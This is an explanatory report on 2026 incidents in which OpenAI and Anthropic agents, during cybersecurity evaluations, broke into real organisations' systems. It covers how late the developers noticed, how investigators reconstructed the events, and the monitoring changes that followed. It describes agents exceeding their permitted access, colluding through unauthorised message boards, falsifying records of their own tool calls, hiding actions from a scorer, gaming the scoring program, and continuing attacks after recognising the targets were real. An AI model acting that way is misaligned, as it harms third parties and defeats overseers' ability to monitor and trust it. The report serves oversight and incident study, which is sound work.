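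*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, from Idaho National Laboratory (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), sets out when developers should involve people in such evaluations. It lists automated and human checks for every stage from preparing the data to monitoring the finished system. The checks before deployment include tests of users' actual work and a comparative study with people. The paper's own example of an evaluation with people concerned trust in a model that searches a nuclear regulator's documents, rather than one that explains faults.

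The experiments on the grid, the chemical plant, the games and the household forecasts involved no operators. They also do not show how well such explanations would help the people who run communication networks, aircraft or robots. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed a fluent but wrong explanation would mislead an operator.

A simulator study could test that assumption. Operators would handle the same faults with and without the language model's explanation added to PRO-AID's output, while researchers recorded what they did and how long they took. Some cases would need to include a false sensor reading or a wrong diagnosis, to show whether the explanation increases overreliance. Raval and colleagues suggest that asking even about ten people to pick out the corrupted explanations would show whether the assumption holds. With a group that small, as in the Microsoft studies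 of agent displays, researchers could detect only a very large effect.

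## What did operators see in the agent incidents of 2026?

An operator can look for the step where an agent failed only after someone has noticed a failure. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered, days or months afterwards, that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had kept records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. These records later explained much of what had happened, but they had not led anyone to stop the agents in time.

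### How long it took to notice

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents running on two of its models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and were not supposed to have open internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

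Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations during the evaluations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start, 7 from the end |
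| Breaches by Claude models | From April | 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal by OpenAI's agents | June | August | Between one and three months |

The nine days for Hugging Face leave out earlier signs that something was wrong. OpenAI's report lists several:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
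- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal software service. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** the service had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
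- **19 July:** another alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The investigation that followed led to Hugging Face a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

In June, the responders had already detected the behaviour and worked out where it came from, but they did not foresee what it would lead to. Their diagnosis also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI says that in early July these leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

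The July repair closed the weaknesses the agents had used, but the agents still had the same kind of task, and by 8 July they were exchanging messages again. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task kept looking for ways around it, even after the service was rebuilt.

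### Who made the connection

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not tell from them which model was responsible.

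OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face access credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. To find the cause, the companies had to compare Hugging Face's record of the attack with OpenAI's records of the agents.

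OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a search on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had identified all three incidents, which had gone unnoticed since April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Such rare events are hard to monitor. If a monitor caught all six but also wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, staff would have to find the six among about 147 alerts. They could manage that in a single review, but less easily if the alerts arrived at night and each one might require someone to stop an experiment.

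The public record covers only incidents that came to light, and staff can know about an incident long before it is announced. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki site, only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

### Why nobody could have read it live

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

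The agents sent the messages over roughly five days, or about ten a minute around the clock. Many were strings of capital letters and abbreviations that the investigators could not interpret without extensive context. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so someone watching live would first have had to find the 1,200 that were communicating.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and most ran to many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

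According to a search of all the transcripts, none of the agents alerted a human either, though between three and six considered it.

### How investigators reconstructed the attack

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity, so the investigators asked for a broader set. On their third visit they received almost 1,200, some of which they already had.

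To check whether this set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the run that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more. The investigators concluded that they had the transcripts of nearly all the agents involved, although many had small gaps. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from moments when an agent checked the clock.

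Wijk and colleagues could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The analysing model made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. It left a lot of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first had overstated the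 problem.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They saw no specific sign that the model had deliberately misled them, but they could not rule it out. Language models find the failed step in a single log only some of the time, and the logs in this case contained billions of tokens.

### Altered records

The first search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own tool calls. On their third visit, the investigators searched specifically for this tampering and found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. A falsified entry could show a different command from the one the agent had run, or a false result. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests. More skilful tampering would have been harder to see, so the true number may be higher.

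An action trace therefore loses its advantage over a model's own account if the agent can interfere with the software that records it.

The two reports differ on how far the tampering reached. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say the false entries appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs from those transcripts. A team investigating its own agents should compare the trace with records the agents cannot reach, such as the bank's record of each refund.

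### What the written reasoning added

The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). The reasoning showed that many of them knew Hugging Face was out of bounds. An investigator who saw only their actions might have thought they had mistaken it for part of the exercise.

The reasoning also separated Anthropic's three cases, which looked alike from outside:

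- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each, it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded late in its run that its target was real, and stopped.

Clearer information about which systems were real might have stopped Mythos 5, but Opus 4.7 carried on after working out which ones were. Anthropic thinks that stating the limits of the exercise in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents, but it does not report rerunning the tests with that change. It also warns against drawing firm conclusions about the three models from isolated incidents.

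OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. These experiments are preliminary, and the outside investigators did not examine them.

OpenAI also searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that the main model behind the attack had increasingly probed systems outside its task during training runs that contributed to it. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common. The warning signs were in the training records before July, but OpenAI found them only when it reviewed the records in light of the attack.

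Even with the reasoning available, the two reports describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that it would accept a solution they had obtained by cheating. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. It labeled the scoring program as the main interest of about 60% and solutions or other runs as the main interest of about 30%, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

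If the agents attacked mainly to get solutions, removing published answers from the internet should make another attack less likely. If they attacked to learn how the scoring program worked, they might attack any system that seemed to contain information about it. To test these explanations, the investigators would have needed to rerun the agents with one thing changed, but they could not because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

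Investigators may not always find such open reasoning. The agents tried to hide their actions from an automated scorer but seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring.

### What the outside investigators could not check

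OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, none of which covered how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had responded. The dates of the alerts and the decisions that followed therefore come from OpenAI's own account, which the investigators did not see before publication.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

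### What the developers changed

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the written reasoning of coding agents used by employees, not research runs like these. The company is now extending this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitors check the models' actions as well as any available reasoning.

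OpenAI wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed this, and OpenAI designed the system knowing what the attack looked like. The claim also doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. An early warning would be needed, because on 11 July agents shared the stolen credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of internal data from a Hugging Face server.

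Anthropic says real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped reveal its own incidents sooner. It plans to expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them, and check outside suppliers of test environments more rigorously.

OpenAI's most important change may be that staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing an internal service, but the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary.
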